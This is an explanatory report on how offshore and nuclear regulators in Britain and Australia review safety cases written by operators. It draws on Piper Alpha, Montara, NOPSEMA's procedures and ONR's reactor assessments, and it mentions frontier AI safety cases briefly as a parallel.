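# How Regulators with Fewer Staff and Less Knowledge Review Safety Cases Written by Operators

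## What is a safety case, and why does the operator write it?

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a hazardous system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Oil platforms, nuclear power stations and military aircraft all have them. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the system, usually writes the case. British safety law also calls the operator the "duty holder", and nuclear law calls it the "licensee". A regulator, a public body with legal power to refuse the case or stop the activity, must then judge the case, usually with far fewer staff than the operator and less knowledge of the system.

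### The parts of a case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to link claims to evidence through arguments (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). A claim is a statement about safety that could turn out false. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, calculations or maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it distinguishes a safety case from a collection of certificates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. It also states the method's presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

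On a hypothetical platform, 80 people live next to a gas compressor. The operator claims that if gas catches fire around the compressor, everyone can shelter in the accommodation block until rescue comes. Its argument is that the block's fire wall would hold for 60 minutes against the largest fire that gas in the area could fuel, and that evacuation takes 40 minutes. Its evidence is a furnace test of the wall panels, a calculation of how much gas could burn, and the timings of four evacuation drills.

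All of those documents might be accurate and the claim might still be false. Suppose the calculation assumes that a valve on the incoming pipeline shuts within a minute of the alarm. If the valve sticks, the fire will burn for longer than the wall can withstand it. A specific doubt like this, which would invalidate a step in the argument if true, is called a defeater. A reviewer who only confirmed that the furnace test was genuine and the calculations were correct would miss it. The evidence also applies only to the conditions it covers. If the operator brings 40 extra maintenance workers aboard for the summer, the drills no longer show how long evacuation takes.

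### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

The offshore version of the safety case was a response to the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded, fires spread, and pipelines fed more gas into the burning platform. The disaster killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the gas probably leaked because staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing, according to an MP's summary in Hansard (1990), Parliament's official record.

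When the inquiry reported on 12 November 1990, the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, gave the Commons its main findings (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the Piper Alpha disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted the company over some of them, but its inspection system put too little weight on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

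The department was also thinly staffed. Frank Dobson, replying for the opposition, said it had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the fire, and that nine of the 46 posts in its safety section were vacant. He also quoted Cullen's description of the inspectors as "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60, and that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of inspection in its own terms. The two men seem to have been counting different people, and each had a political reason to choose his figure. Cullen recommended changes that went well beyond hiring more inspectors.

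Until then offshore regulation had been mostly prescriptive, meaning that the state wrote detailed rules, operators complied, and inspectors checked. A prescriptive rule might specify the thickness and material of a fire wall. Under goal-setting regulation, the state sets the required result (for example, that people must be able to survive until rescue), and the operator chooses how to achieve it and has to show that the chosen means are good enough. According to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, Cullen thought that the department's attachment to narrow rules had held back offshore safety by "many years". Dobson pointed out that a government committee under J. H. Burgoyne had already recommended goal-setting in 1980.

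Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The central one was that each operator should assess its installation systematically and present the result to a single regulator as a safety case. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took on that role in April 1991. The first offshore safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to a later HSE evaluation. Some detailed rules stayed in force, as Cullen had expected.

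The operator writes the safety case, even though it stands to gain from a favourable verdict, because only the operator can put effective safety management in place on its own installation and so must be responsible for it. Tony Barrell, the first head of HSE's offshore division, gave this official explanation in a conference paper, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). Writing the case also forces managers to work through how their plant could kill people, which Barrell considered a main justification for the regime, ahead of making surveillance easier for the regulator. ONR likewise says that the primary purpose of a nuclear safety case is to give the operator the information it needs to run the facility safely.

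There is also a practical reason for the operator to write the safety case. It has the drawings, the maintenance history and the crew, and a regulator writing the case would first have to get that information from the operator. This makes the operator better placed than anyone else to find out how its plant might fail, but it may not already know. On Piper Alpha, Occidental's own night shift did not know the state of its pump.

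It is hard to establish whether the change made platforms safer. Taf Powell, then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in the foreword to HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* in 2006 that incident numbers had fallen and that the safety case regime had played a significant part. But he was judging his own agency's regime, and much else changed in the North Sea over those years. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners across industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

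### How safe is safe enough?

British law requires an operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but not to remove it entirely. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

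So the operator may refuse a measure only when C/B exceeds some number greater than one, where C is the net cost of the measure and B is the value of the harm it would prevent. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that the operator has to subtract its own savings, such as lower plant replacement costs, to get C. Nobody has fixed the number that C/B must exceed, and HSE (2025) does not define what counts as "gross".

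Some invented figures show how much room this leaves. Suppose a second pipeline valve would cut the yearly chance of a fire that kills 20 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That prevents 0.001 expected deaths a year, or 0.025 over a platform life of 25 years. At £2 million for each death prevented, B is £50,000. If the valve costs £200,000, the ratio of cost to B is 4, and engineers might disagree about whether that disproportion is gross. Now suppose the estimate of fire frequency was ten times too low, which is easy to imagine for such a rare event. B becomes £500,000, the ratio falls to 0.4, and the operator plainly has to fit the valve. The decision depends on the fire frequency, which the reviewer cannot observe directly.

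HSE tells inspectors to look first for relevant good practice, meaning approved codes, recognised standards and what the industry normally does, and treats it as the minimum. Where good practice fully covers a hazard, as it often does, the operator need not explicitly weigh cost against risk. But HSE adds that under safety case regimes, good practice for some hazards may not exist or may not go far enough. The reviewer must then rely on engineering judgement and any numbers the operator has produced. Barrell warned against substituting quantified risk assessment, the formal calculation of accident probabilities, for that judgement. HSE dropped the specific requirement for quantified risk assessment when it revised the regulations in 2005.

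The same revision changed the legal wording, so a British offshore case no longer has to demonstrate explicitly that major accident risks are ALARP. It has to demonstrate compliance with health and safety law, which contains the "reasonably practicable" duty, and HSE maintained that the standard had not dropped. Australia's offshore regulations keep ALARP as an express aim. *The safety case in context* (2022), a guide from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, gives a plain-language version that is looser than the English test. It says the operator adds controls until cost or difficulty outweighs the further benefit, and it doesn't mention gross disproportion.

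### Who decides, and what acceptance means

Under NOPSEMA, as in Britain, the operator owns the case. The regulator accepts or rejects it, then inspects whether the operator is following it. Offshore cases concentrate on what Australian law calls major accident events, those that could kill several people at or near the facility, because managers tend to neglect such rare events in favour of everyday problems.

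The current law in British waters is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The regulator is a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. The operator of a production platform must submit its case at least six months before starting up, unless the regulator allows less time, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted it. The case must demonstrate, among other things, that the management system is adequate, that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that suitable measures control the risks. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. The regulator can order revisions, and if it finds them unacceptable, it can suspend the case, which shuts the platform down.

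Requiring HSE to accept or reject each offshore safety case went further than the existing rules for onshore chemical plants. Those plants had to send HSE safety reports, but the reports only had to supply information. The onshore rules followed the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 workers, and the 1976 Seveso dioxin release in Italy. When critics noted the difference, Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to require operators to demonstrate safety and then decline to say whether they had. Barrell added that workers on an isolated platform had nowhere to escape to and deserved the extra assurance.

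HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a set of instructions to its own inspectors, explains that accepting a safety case means judging professionally that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". The instructions define "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove", so evidence that is good on its face should normally be enough, and inspectors should use their judgement in preference to extensive scrutiny. The instructions also state that "No verification is involved" for the facts in the document. HSE relies on what the operator wrote and any clarifications it gave during the assessment, which is why the instructions treat a deliberately misleading case as a serious contravention.

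HSE wrote those instructions for the 2005 regulations, which now cover only internal waters such as estuaries, but it describes the principles for both sets of regulations as broadly the same. Inspectors check the real platform mainly in later inspections, when they sample whether the operator does what its case describes. Acceptance is therefore a permission to operate. The public can take it to mean that a competent outsider found the argument adequate on paper, but the operator remains responsible for safety.

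### Two gaps and a filter

A regulator can be outmatched by an operator in three ways, which can occur separately and need different remedies.

The expertise gap is the difference between what the operator knows about its system and what the reviewer knows or can find out. A reviewer who has never worked with high-pressure compressors may have unlimited time to read the page about the sticking valve and still see nothing wrong with it. The resource gap concerns staff, time and money. An excellent compressor engineer with two weeks to assess an 800-page case may never reach that page. If Dobson's account is fair, Cullen's inspectors had both problems, since there were too few of them and they were poorly trained.

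Money helps with the resource gap fairly quickly. HSE's offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, 108 of them inspectors, and the government promised to raise its budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Barrell rightly reported these figures as encouraging progress, but they don't measure whether the new inspectors understood the plants as well as the people who ran them.

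The remaining difficulty is that the operator controls what the reviewer sees. The operator chooses which tests to run, which results go into the case and how to describe them. Even an expert reviewer with unlimited time could not spot the sticking valve if the operator had left out its failure record and the rest of the case gave no hint of it. The 2015 regulations require the operator to supply any further information necessary for acceptance, but a reviewer has to suspect that something is missing before asking for it, and that takes expertise and time.

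AI developers' risk reports raise the same problem. In these reports, a company argues how much catastrophic risk its own models pose, and the company both knows the models best and largely decides what outsiders see of them. Buhl and colleagues named three main challenges that must be met before safety cases can inform decisions about AI, one of which is that developers and regulators need to build enough capacity to review them.

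## How do offshore regulators review a case in the time they have?

Offshore regulators work to a deadline, reading the whole safety case in general terms and a few parts closely. NOPSEMA, the Australian regulator, publishes the procedure its assessors follow, so outsiders can see how a case is handled from submission to decision.

In this section, the hypothetical platform described earlier, where 80 people live next to a gas compressor, is planned for Australian waters. The operator has a design and needs an accepted safety case before work begins at the offshore site.

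### One case, step by step

NOPSEMA gets involved before the operator submits a safety case. According to NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), the operator of a new production facility must notify the regulator of the design while there is still time to change it. They must also agree on the scope of an independent validation, or NOPSEMA will refuse the case.

When a safety case arrives, staff run an entry check, which NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) calls "pre-assessment". They confirm that the sender is the operator, that the contact details are complete, and that it is clear which regulation applies. They don't judge safety at this stage, but they can send a case that fails the check straight back to the operator.

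Under NOPSEMA's *Assessment Policy* (2024), a lead assessor then defines the scope of the assessment, works with a team that has the relevant technical and operational experience, and acts as the operator's point of contact. Large and complex submissions get more people and time. Within a submission, the team concentrates on the sources of most of the risk and on the most important controls. It generally assumes that the operator's information is correct.

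Assessors then do a general reading, checking whether the case suits the particular facility and the work planned there, and whether it contains every item the regulations require. A case copied from a sister platform with a different compressor should fail at this stage.

Some requirements always get a detailed look:

- The operator has identified which control measures are critical to safety.
- Its formal safety assessment, the operator's own study of what could go wrong, finds every hazard that could cause a major accident event, estimates likelihood and consequences, and identifies the controls needed to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.
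- The safety management system is comprehensive and integrated, and it reduces risks to that same standard.
- The workforce took an effective part in developing the case and will be able to form an informed opinion of the risks.

For everything on that list except workforce consultation, NOPSEMA says that examining every aspect in detail is impractical, so assessors examine only a sample of topics in depth. On the hypothetical platform, they would certainly check that the operator had listed a gas fire at the compressor, estimated its likelihood and named the fire wall and the pipeline valve as controls. They would ask how often the valve sticks only if the sample covered it.

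For a new case, or the full revision due every five years, the team must study at least three topics in detail, including at least two specific major accident events wherever possible. The team may do less if the case covers only a small part of a facility's life and few such events. The choice of topics depends on earlier assessments, inspections and investigations, and on factors such as the level of risk, uncertainty, new technology, and the timing and location of the work.

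Suppose the operator has identified 12 major accident events. If the team picks the compressor fire, it will follow the accident from the leak through the valve and the fire wall to the evacuation, and will have a good chance of questioning the assumption that the valve shuts within a minute. If it picks a blowout and a ship collision instead, the compressor fire will be one of ten events that get only the lighter reading.

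Even on the topics they sample, assessors work largely from the operator's summaries. NOPSEMA's *Safety case content and level of detail* (2022) says that a case must stand alone and should describe supporting studies rather than include them, giving their main findings, assumptions and limitations. An assessor can ask for a fuller description of the fire and explosion analysis but would not request the analysis itself.

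This keeps cases shorter. NOPSEMA has had trouble with operators who paste in their entire emergency response plan, and with others who only promise to do a study. But it also means the assessor learns about the one-minute assumption only if the operator recognised it as an assumption worth reporting.

### Deadlines, questions and refusals

The regulations and NOPSEMA's own policy set these limits:

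| | New case | Revised case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify the operator of a decision | 90 days | 30 days |
| Usual maximum number of requests for further information | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum time the operator must have to answer each request | 30 days | 10 days |
| Time to change and resubmit after a proposed rejection | Up to 180 days | Up to 180 days |
| Topics studied in detail | 3 or more | 3 or more at the five-yearly revision, otherwise depending on the change |

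Two requests on a new case could take 60 of the 90 days, if the operator uses only the minimum 30 days it must be given for each answer. That leaves NOPSEMA 30 days to read the case, write its questions and write up its decision. But NOPSEMA acknowledges that requests can push an assessment past the normal period, and the regulations let it tell an operator within the 90 days that it cannot decide yet and propose a new timetable.

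NOPSEMA's policy discourages assessors from using that freedom to keep asking questions. If they are unable to accept a case and nothing else explains their reluctance, NOPSEMA wants them to treat it as evidence that the case is poor and refuse the case. The policy also discourages conditional acceptance, which is legal but requires exceptional circumstances and the chief executive's agreement.

This is a sensible rule for an outnumbered reviewer. An assessor who negotiates every defect ends up helping to write the case, and someone has to check later that the operator has met each condition. Refusal puts the work back on the operator, which has more people to do it. But assessors must be willing to refuse a case when a project is waiting for it. If a refusal could disrupt a project's schedule and attract media or ministerial attention, NOPSEMA has assessors refer it to an internal compliance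 committee. This might protect assessors from pressure or add to it, depending on who is on the committee.

Before rejecting a case, NOPSEMA gives the operator a chance to revise it, and the assessment period starts again when the operator resubmits. For a new case, 90 days of assessment, 180 days of rewriting and another 90 days of assessment add up to nearly a year. If the second version also fails, NOPSEMA must reject it, but the operator may then make a new submission.

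Refusing a revision has less effect, because the previously accepted case stays in force and the facility can keep operating under it. After a final rejection, NOPSEMA must also consider withdrawing its acceptance of the old case. It rarely proposes to do so, and its *Quarterly Tables 2025* record only one notice of intent to withdraw acceptance in 2024 and 2025.

Refusals are fairly common. In 2025 NOPSEMA completed 14 assessments of new cases and accepted 86%, and completed 99 assessments of revisions and accepted 82%. It therefore refused two new cases and about 18 revisions, more than one in six overall. NOPSEMA's *Quarterly performance tables Q3 2024* imply a lower rate for the first nine months of 2024, with seven refusals out of 57. These figures don't distinguish cases refused for an inadequate fire wall from those refused for inadequate paperwork on workforce consultation, so they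 are better evidence that NOPSEMA is willing to refuse cases than that it can find dangerous flaws.

In 2025 NOPSEMA notified every operator on time, for both new cases and revisions. This doesn't show that 90 days is enough for a review, because NOPSEMA judges timeliness by its first written notice, and a notice that it needs more time would also meet the legal deadline.

### Staff and workload

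Most of the cases that assessors review are revisions. From 2017 to 2025, NOPSEMA gave notice on 124 new cases and 695 revised ones, or roughly 14 and 77 a year (*Annual Data Tables*, 2026). Except in the five-yearly revisions, assessors mostly look at what the operator has changed.

NOPSEMA's *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report* gives a fuller picture of one financial year. The agency received 16 new cases and 98 revisions, and 168 facilities were paying safety case levies, 79 of them pipelines. If every new case took 90 days and every revision 30, the number under assessment on an average day would be:

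(16 × 90 + 98 × 30) / 365 ≈ 12

As well as reviewing twelve cases at a time, the agency carried out 80 safety inspections that year, responded to 93 proposed scopes of validation and dealt with 590 safety incidents and complaints, not all of which led to a full investigation.

NOPSEMA's average staffing was about 171, against 202 approved positions in June 2025. The 171 covers the whole agency, including environmental specialists, well engineers, lawyers and the people who regulate offshore wind, so the number who can assess a safety case must be a good deal smaller. Dividing 114 cases by 171 staff would therefore greatly understate the number of cases per assessor.

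Staff turnover affects the expertise gap as well as the resource gap. NOPSEMA's *Annual Report 2024-25* says that about 90% of positions were filled, and that 41 people joined during the year and 21 left. If all the newcomers stayed, close to a quarter of the staff had been there for less than a year. Some newcomers bring deep knowledge from industry. The deputy chief executive in charge of assessment and inspection, who joined in 2023, had spent more than 20 years at Shell.

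Pay doesn't look like the obvious obstacle to recruitment. NOPSEMA spent A$43.7 million on employee benefits in 2024–25, an average of around A$256,000 per person, including pension contributions and other costs. The agency calls its packages "highly competitive". But an average across executives, engineers and administrators is a crude guide. It doesn't show how an engineer's pay compares with what an oil company would offer, which is what matters for recruitment.

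NOPSEMA is funded mainly by levies on the industry. It was unsure of that revenue early in the year, so it spent cautiously and recruitment fell behind. By June 2025 the agency had spent A$9.1 million less than its budget and had a surplus of A$33.9 million, helped by A$20 million in extra government funding. A regulator that depends on levies can apparently be short of staff even in a year when it has a surplus, because it has to commit to salaries before it knows its income.

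### The British procedure

HSE also scrutinises cases selectively, guided by its published assessment principles. It has specialist teams for particular disciplines. HSE's *Offshore topics* explains, for example, that the Corrosion and Materials Specialist Team deals with internal and external corrosion that threatens pressure systems.

A specialist who sees the same problem on many platforms can narrow the expertise gap in that discipline. But dividing the work by discipline has a weakness, because accidents cross disciplines. On the hypothetical platform, a valve engineer might consider a slow valve tolerable, a fire engineer might accept the wall's 60-minute rating, and an evacuation specialist might be happy with the drills. Someone has to consider these three judgments together. NOPSEMA's practice of sampling whole accident events makes it more natural to do so, but only for the events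 it samples.

British records also allow a rough comparison between the costs of writing and reviewing cases. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, collected evidence for HSE on how the 2015 regulations had worked. Between 2015 and 2018, operators moved 320 existing installations to the new rules. This cost them about £43 million, plus about £2.6 million in the regulator's charges for assessing the submissions.

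That is about £134,000 per installation for compliance and £8,100 for assessment, a ratio of more than 16 to 1. The ratio might differ for a new platform, since these installations already had safety cases under the 2005 regulations. Operators spent some of their money on new requirements, such as a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, which many of them thought had little value.

HSE's *Offshore oil and gas* confirms that HSE recovers the cost of assessment work from operators. If an hour of an inspector's time cost £250, which is an assumption, £8,100 would pay for about 32 hours. Offshore cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, an account of a June 2026 meeting of around 30 senior people from Britain's major hazard industries and their regulators. At three minutes a page, a 600-page case takes 30 hours to read.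 On those figures, HSE could afford to have one person read each case once, with about two hours left for everything else. Inspectors presumably skimmed pages they had seen before, which would free some time for the difficult parts.

The industry is partly responsible for the length of the cases, which is also partly a response to the regulator. Participants in Burger's workshops and interviews felt that safety cases were getting longer and less usable. The Hazards Forum participants thought that operators write such long documents to satisfy regulators, and that very few offshore workers will read one. Longer cases widen the resource gap even if the number of inspectors stays the same.

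### What inspections add

Inspection is meant to catch some of what a paper assessment misses. After the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, the British government asked for an independent review of its own offshore regime. Geoffrey Maitland's review panel (2011), in *Offshore Oil and Gas in the UK*, judged safety cases "on the whole, robust and effective" at identifying risks and suitable measures against them. The panel was less confident that operators reliably did what their cases described. Its members included a senior official from each of the three regulators under review, so its criticism probably deserves more weight than its praise.

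A safety case can follow recognised guidance and still rely on an unreliable control. One example is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades that seals a well in an emergency. After Macondo, HSE found that operators did not always test some of its functions, including the one meant to work automatically when power or communications fail. The industry's standard guidance did not cover those tests. An operator could therefore have truthfully written that it maintained its blowout preventer according to recognised guidance, and a reviewer checking the case against good practice would have had little reason to object. HSE responded by extending its inspections of well operations and pressing the industry to go beyond the guidance.

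In Australia, NOPSEMA uses its assessment findings to guide later inspections, and uses its inspection findings in later assessments. Since January 2022 it has aimed to inspect all facilities regularly and to visit more often where it sees a higher risk of non-compliance, according to the trade magazine Offshore (2021). It carried out 80 safety inspections in 2024–25, up from 65 the year before. These covered subjects including deferred maintenance and structural integrity, which are hard to judge from a document. Participants at the Hazards Forum meeting suggested that a day on site with an experienced inspector might reveal more than the safety case does.

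### Montara

Sampling and inspection don't help much if the regulator barely looks. On 21 August 2009 a well at the Montara oilfield in the Timor Sea, off north-western Australia, blew out and leaked oil and gas for more than ten weeks. Everyone on the rig escaped. PTTEP Australasia operated the field, and the Northern Territory's Department of Resources was responsible for approving the company's well plans. NOPSEMA's predecessor handled safety cases but not those approvals.

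David Borthwick, who led the Montara Commission of Inquiry, reported in 2010 that the operator's poor practices had directly caused the blowout. The cement at the bottom of the well was defective, the operator had not tested it properly, and it had installed only one of two planned backup caps. But Borthwick also found that the department regulating the operator had not been diligent. It should not have approved the drilling programme in July 2009, because the programme did not reflect sensible oilfield practice. He thought the department took a minimalist approach to its duties and had become too comfortable with the operator, so it had little chance of discovering how poor the operator's practices were.

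The programme itself departed from sensible practice, so a competent reader who was prepared to object could have stopped it without access to hidden data. This failure was different from running out of time to read a long safety case. More staff would have helped only if they brought expertise and some independence from the company.

Australia has since moved the review of well plans to the national regulator, NOPSEMA, which has funded the work through levies on wells since June 2011. In 2025 NOPSEMA assessed 28 new well plans, of which it accepted 23 (82%) and turned down five. It accepted all 33 revisions. The refusals show that approval of a new plan is no longer a formality, but they don't show whether the reviewers refused the right plans.

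### Different inspectors, different answers

Operators tend to complain about inconsistency. According to the Hazards Forum, different inspectors who assess the same installation at different times reach different conclusions. Operators who ask what the law requires are sometimes told that only a court can settle it. Few operators argue, because the operator, not the inspector, bears the consequences of a wrong guess. Some now read ALARP as "as low as the regulator will permit" and do more than they think the law requires because that is cheaper than a dispute.

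The complaint is plausible, but it came from a discussion covering several industries and without a count of how often inspectors disagree. Sampling also makes some disagreement unavoidable. Two competent teams that sample different accident events in the same case can legitimately find different faults, and an operator that passed in 2020 may learn in 2025 of a problem that was there all along. Goal-setting law adds to the disagreement because it leaves inspectors to judge what is reasonable.

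NOPSEMA tries to limit the variation by requiring every team to follow the same process, having team directors review findings across operators, and auditing whether staff followed procedure. When it rejects a case, it gives the operator written reasons and offers a meeting. These measures should make the method consistent, but they are less likely to make two teams agree on whether a particular valve is good enough.

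The Hazards Forum participants favoured more standardised assessment, along with industry forums where operators could practise challenging a regulator's interpretation. Standardisation would save reviewers time because they would not have to learn each operator's own method before judging it. Too much standardisation would bring back the narrow rules that Cullen blamed for holding back safety before Piper Alpha. Most of the operators, safety representatives and regulators whom Burger consulted still thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore, although some of them were unhappy with how the regulator had handled and assessed their latest submissions.

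## How much deeper do nuclear regulators go, and at what cost?

An offshore assessor in Australia normally has 90 days to decide on a new safety case and must study at least three topics in detail. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, took five years to assess the UK HPR1000, a reactor design proposed by China General Nuclear and the French company EDF. ONR's inspectors covered 21 technical disciplines.

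They did this through generic design assessment, which ONR and the Environment Agency developed in 2006. It takes place before anyone has chosen a site or committed money to construction, so a design change means revising drawings rather than rebuilding the plant. Designers don't have to take part, but the government expects them to.

### How ONR assesses a design

According to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), the assessment follows the structure of a safety case. After a preparatory step, inspectors examine the designer's main claims, then the arguments for those claims, and finally the evidence. Inspectors assessing the hypothetical platform this way would first examine the shelter argument's assumptions about the pipeline valve, and only then read the furnace test report.

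Inspectors judge safety cases against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which are published expectations on subjects from fault analysis to leadership. ONR tells inspectors to apply the principles in proportion to the radiological hazard, and it lets operators choose the format of the case. Designers can read the principles in advance to learn what inspectors will look for, but inspectors still have to judge whether a designer's answer is good enough.

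Regulators also look hardest where the hazard is greatest. The reactor pressure vessel, which is made of steel and holds the nuclear fuel, gets special attention because nothing could prevent a large release of radiation if it failed. ONR (2024) expects designers of such components to comply with the design code and also to test how easily the steel fractures, calculate what size of defect it could tolerate, and show that the planned inspections would find a defect large enough to matter.

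Before the final step, ONR's inspectors in each discipline write a plan listing the aspects they will concentrate on, the standards they will use and any doubts left over from earlier steps. ONR shares these plans with the designer, which helps the designer prepare but also reveals roughly which parts of the case will get less attention.

When reviewers divide the work by discipline, they can miss dangerous combinations, as they can offshore. For the UK HPR1000, ONR identified 22 topics that crossed disciplines and gave each one a mixed team, a technical lead and a sponsor to resolve disagreements. One topic was ventilation, which had caused trouble in earlier assessments and matters to many disciplines because electronics and other safety equipment can fail if they overheat.

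ONR grades its questions and objections by seriousness:

| Grade | Meaning | Number ONR raised on the UK HPR1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory query | A request for clarification or more information, which need not imply a fault | 1,681 |
| Regulatory observation | A potential shortfall that the designer must do new work to resolve | 56 |
| Regulatory issue | A serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance | 0 |

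ONR has used its top grade, the regulatory issue, for an earlier design, Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR. The issue concerned the design's probabilistic safety analysis, the calculation of how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. According to World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue*, ONR called the problem a "serious regulatory shortfall", and Hitachi-GE had to produce a comprehensive analysis covering the reactor, the spent fuel pool and other facilities before ONR was satisfied.

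When ONR has too few people, or lacks a specialist skill or tool, it hires technical support contractors. On the UK HPR1000 it awarded 26 contracts in 16 disciplines, worth about £9.3 million. In mechanical engineering, for instance, contractors did independent reviews and analyses. Experienced inspectors write the specification and supervise the work, and ONR alone makes the regulatory decision. Contractors can narrow both the resource gap and the expertise gap, provided ONR's own staff know enough to ask for the right analysis and recognise a poor one.

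After ONR accepts a design, the future operator still needs a site licence, and then ONR's formal consent before it starts any construction that affects nuclear safety. At this stage, called a hold point, ONR concentrates on the site, the operator and whatever has changed since it accepted the design, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment.

A licensed operator must also check its own safety cases before ONR sees them. Under ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), a guide for inspectors, people who did not write the case should review it independently. If ONR still finds a significant problem, inspectors treat it as a sign that the operator's process is faulty, and expect the operator to fix the process as well as the document. This makes good use of a small sample, because a flaw in the part that inspectors read suggests there may be others in the rest. However, ONR often finds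 that cases are unclear or hard to use, which operators should have noticed in their own checks.

### Five years on one reactor

The UK HPR1000 assessment began in January 2017, and ONR accepted the design in February 2022. The last step took 23 months and occupied more than 40 specialist inspectors, and the designer submitted more than 3,400 documents during it. The inspectors and their colleagues attended over 900 technical meetings during the five years.

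If 40 inspectors had worked on nothing else for those 23 months, at 1,600 hours a year each, they would have spent about 123,000 hours. At the £250 an hour assumed earlier for a British offshore inspector, that would cost about £31 million. This rough estimate probably overstates the inspectors' time, since some of them will have had other work, but it leaves out the earlier steps, the managers and the contractors.

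At the same assumed rate, the fees for moving an existing North Sea platform to the 2015 rules paid for about 32 hours of assessment. A new reactor design needs more work than a platform with an accepted safety case, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two regimes. But even if the nuclear estimate is ten times too high, the reactor would still have received nearly 400 times as many hours as the platform.

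ONR still read only a sample. The 3,400 documents come to about 85 for each inspector, and many would have needed attention from more than one discipline. What the extra time mainly allowed was conversation. In the last step ONR sent 1,098 queries, or more than two every working day, whereas NOPSEMA normally limits itself to two requests on a new case. (One NOPSEMA request can contain many questions, so the real difference is smaller than it looks.)

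The designer made 95 design modifications as a result of work done during the assessment. According to ONR's mechanical engineering assessment, the improvements included better fuel handling equipment and a better crane for the spent fuel pool. By the end, ONR considered that the designer had dealt adequately with all 56 observations.

It also left 243 findings for the future operator to resolve during detailed design and on site. NOPSEMA discourages this sort of conditional acceptance. ONR can be more relaxed about it because ONR has further hold points ahead, but the findings will still create work for inspectors later.

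### A flaw in the control system

The best-documented flaw comes from the earlier assessment of the EPR, the reactor EDF is now building at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. EDF and the reactor company AREVA took the design through generic assessment between 2008 and 2012.

A reactor has automatic systems that shut it down or cool it when something goes wrong. Where failure would have severe consequences, designers provide more than one system so that another can act if the first does not. The original UK EPR design had two control and safety technologies, but both relied on software and were originally developed by the same company. ONR objected that they might contain the same bug and fail at the same time. The systems were also complex and highly interconnected, so a fault in one might affect the other.

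Suppose, for illustration, that each system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in a million times. If a tenth of each system's failures come from shared bugs, both fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. A reviewer who checked each system's reliability separately would not see this difference.

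ONR suggested a hardwired backup, which uses no software, and EDF and AREVA had added one to the design by the time the assessment ended. The backup has since also improved security, because an attacker who compromises the computers cannot disable it in the same way.

The Finnish and French regulators had also found the flaw in the EPR, and they issued a joint statement with ONR. The design of the Finnish plant, Olkiluoto 3, already included a hardwired backup, which ONR took as a sign that asking for one was not disproportionate. The case shows that detailed review can find a subtle flaw in a reactor's architecture, but it is weaker evidence that Britain needed to repeat the whole review.

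### Who does the calculations?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the work differently. In principle it prescribes a plant's technical specifications, whereas ONR sets goals.

The NRC also does more of the analysis itself. It maintains its own computer codes, such as TRACE, which simulates how a reactor behaves when it loses coolant, and its staff use them to check applicants' results. An independent calculation can expose errors that a reader would miss, because whoever builds the model has to supply every input, including any that the designer didn't report. To model the compressor fire on the hypothetical platform, a regulator would have to enter a closing time for the pipeline valve, and might well ask where the figure of one minute came from. But the regulator needs people who can build and run such models, and even then its model may rest on the same mistaken physics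 or bad data as the designer's.

This division of labour affects what regulators charge. In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a study ONR commissioned from the consultancy NERA, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) reported that ONR's fees for reactors and other operating facilities appeared significantly lower than American ones. They thought this was probably at least partly because the NRC does analysis that in Britain falls to the operator.

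Lower fees therefore don't show that British regulation is cheaper overall or that British review is shallower. A British operator has to pay its own engineers or consultants for analysis that ONR may then examine, and ONR's fees don't include that expense. A proper comparison of the two systems would add the operator's spending to the regulator's for similar designs, but the NERA comparison covers only fees.

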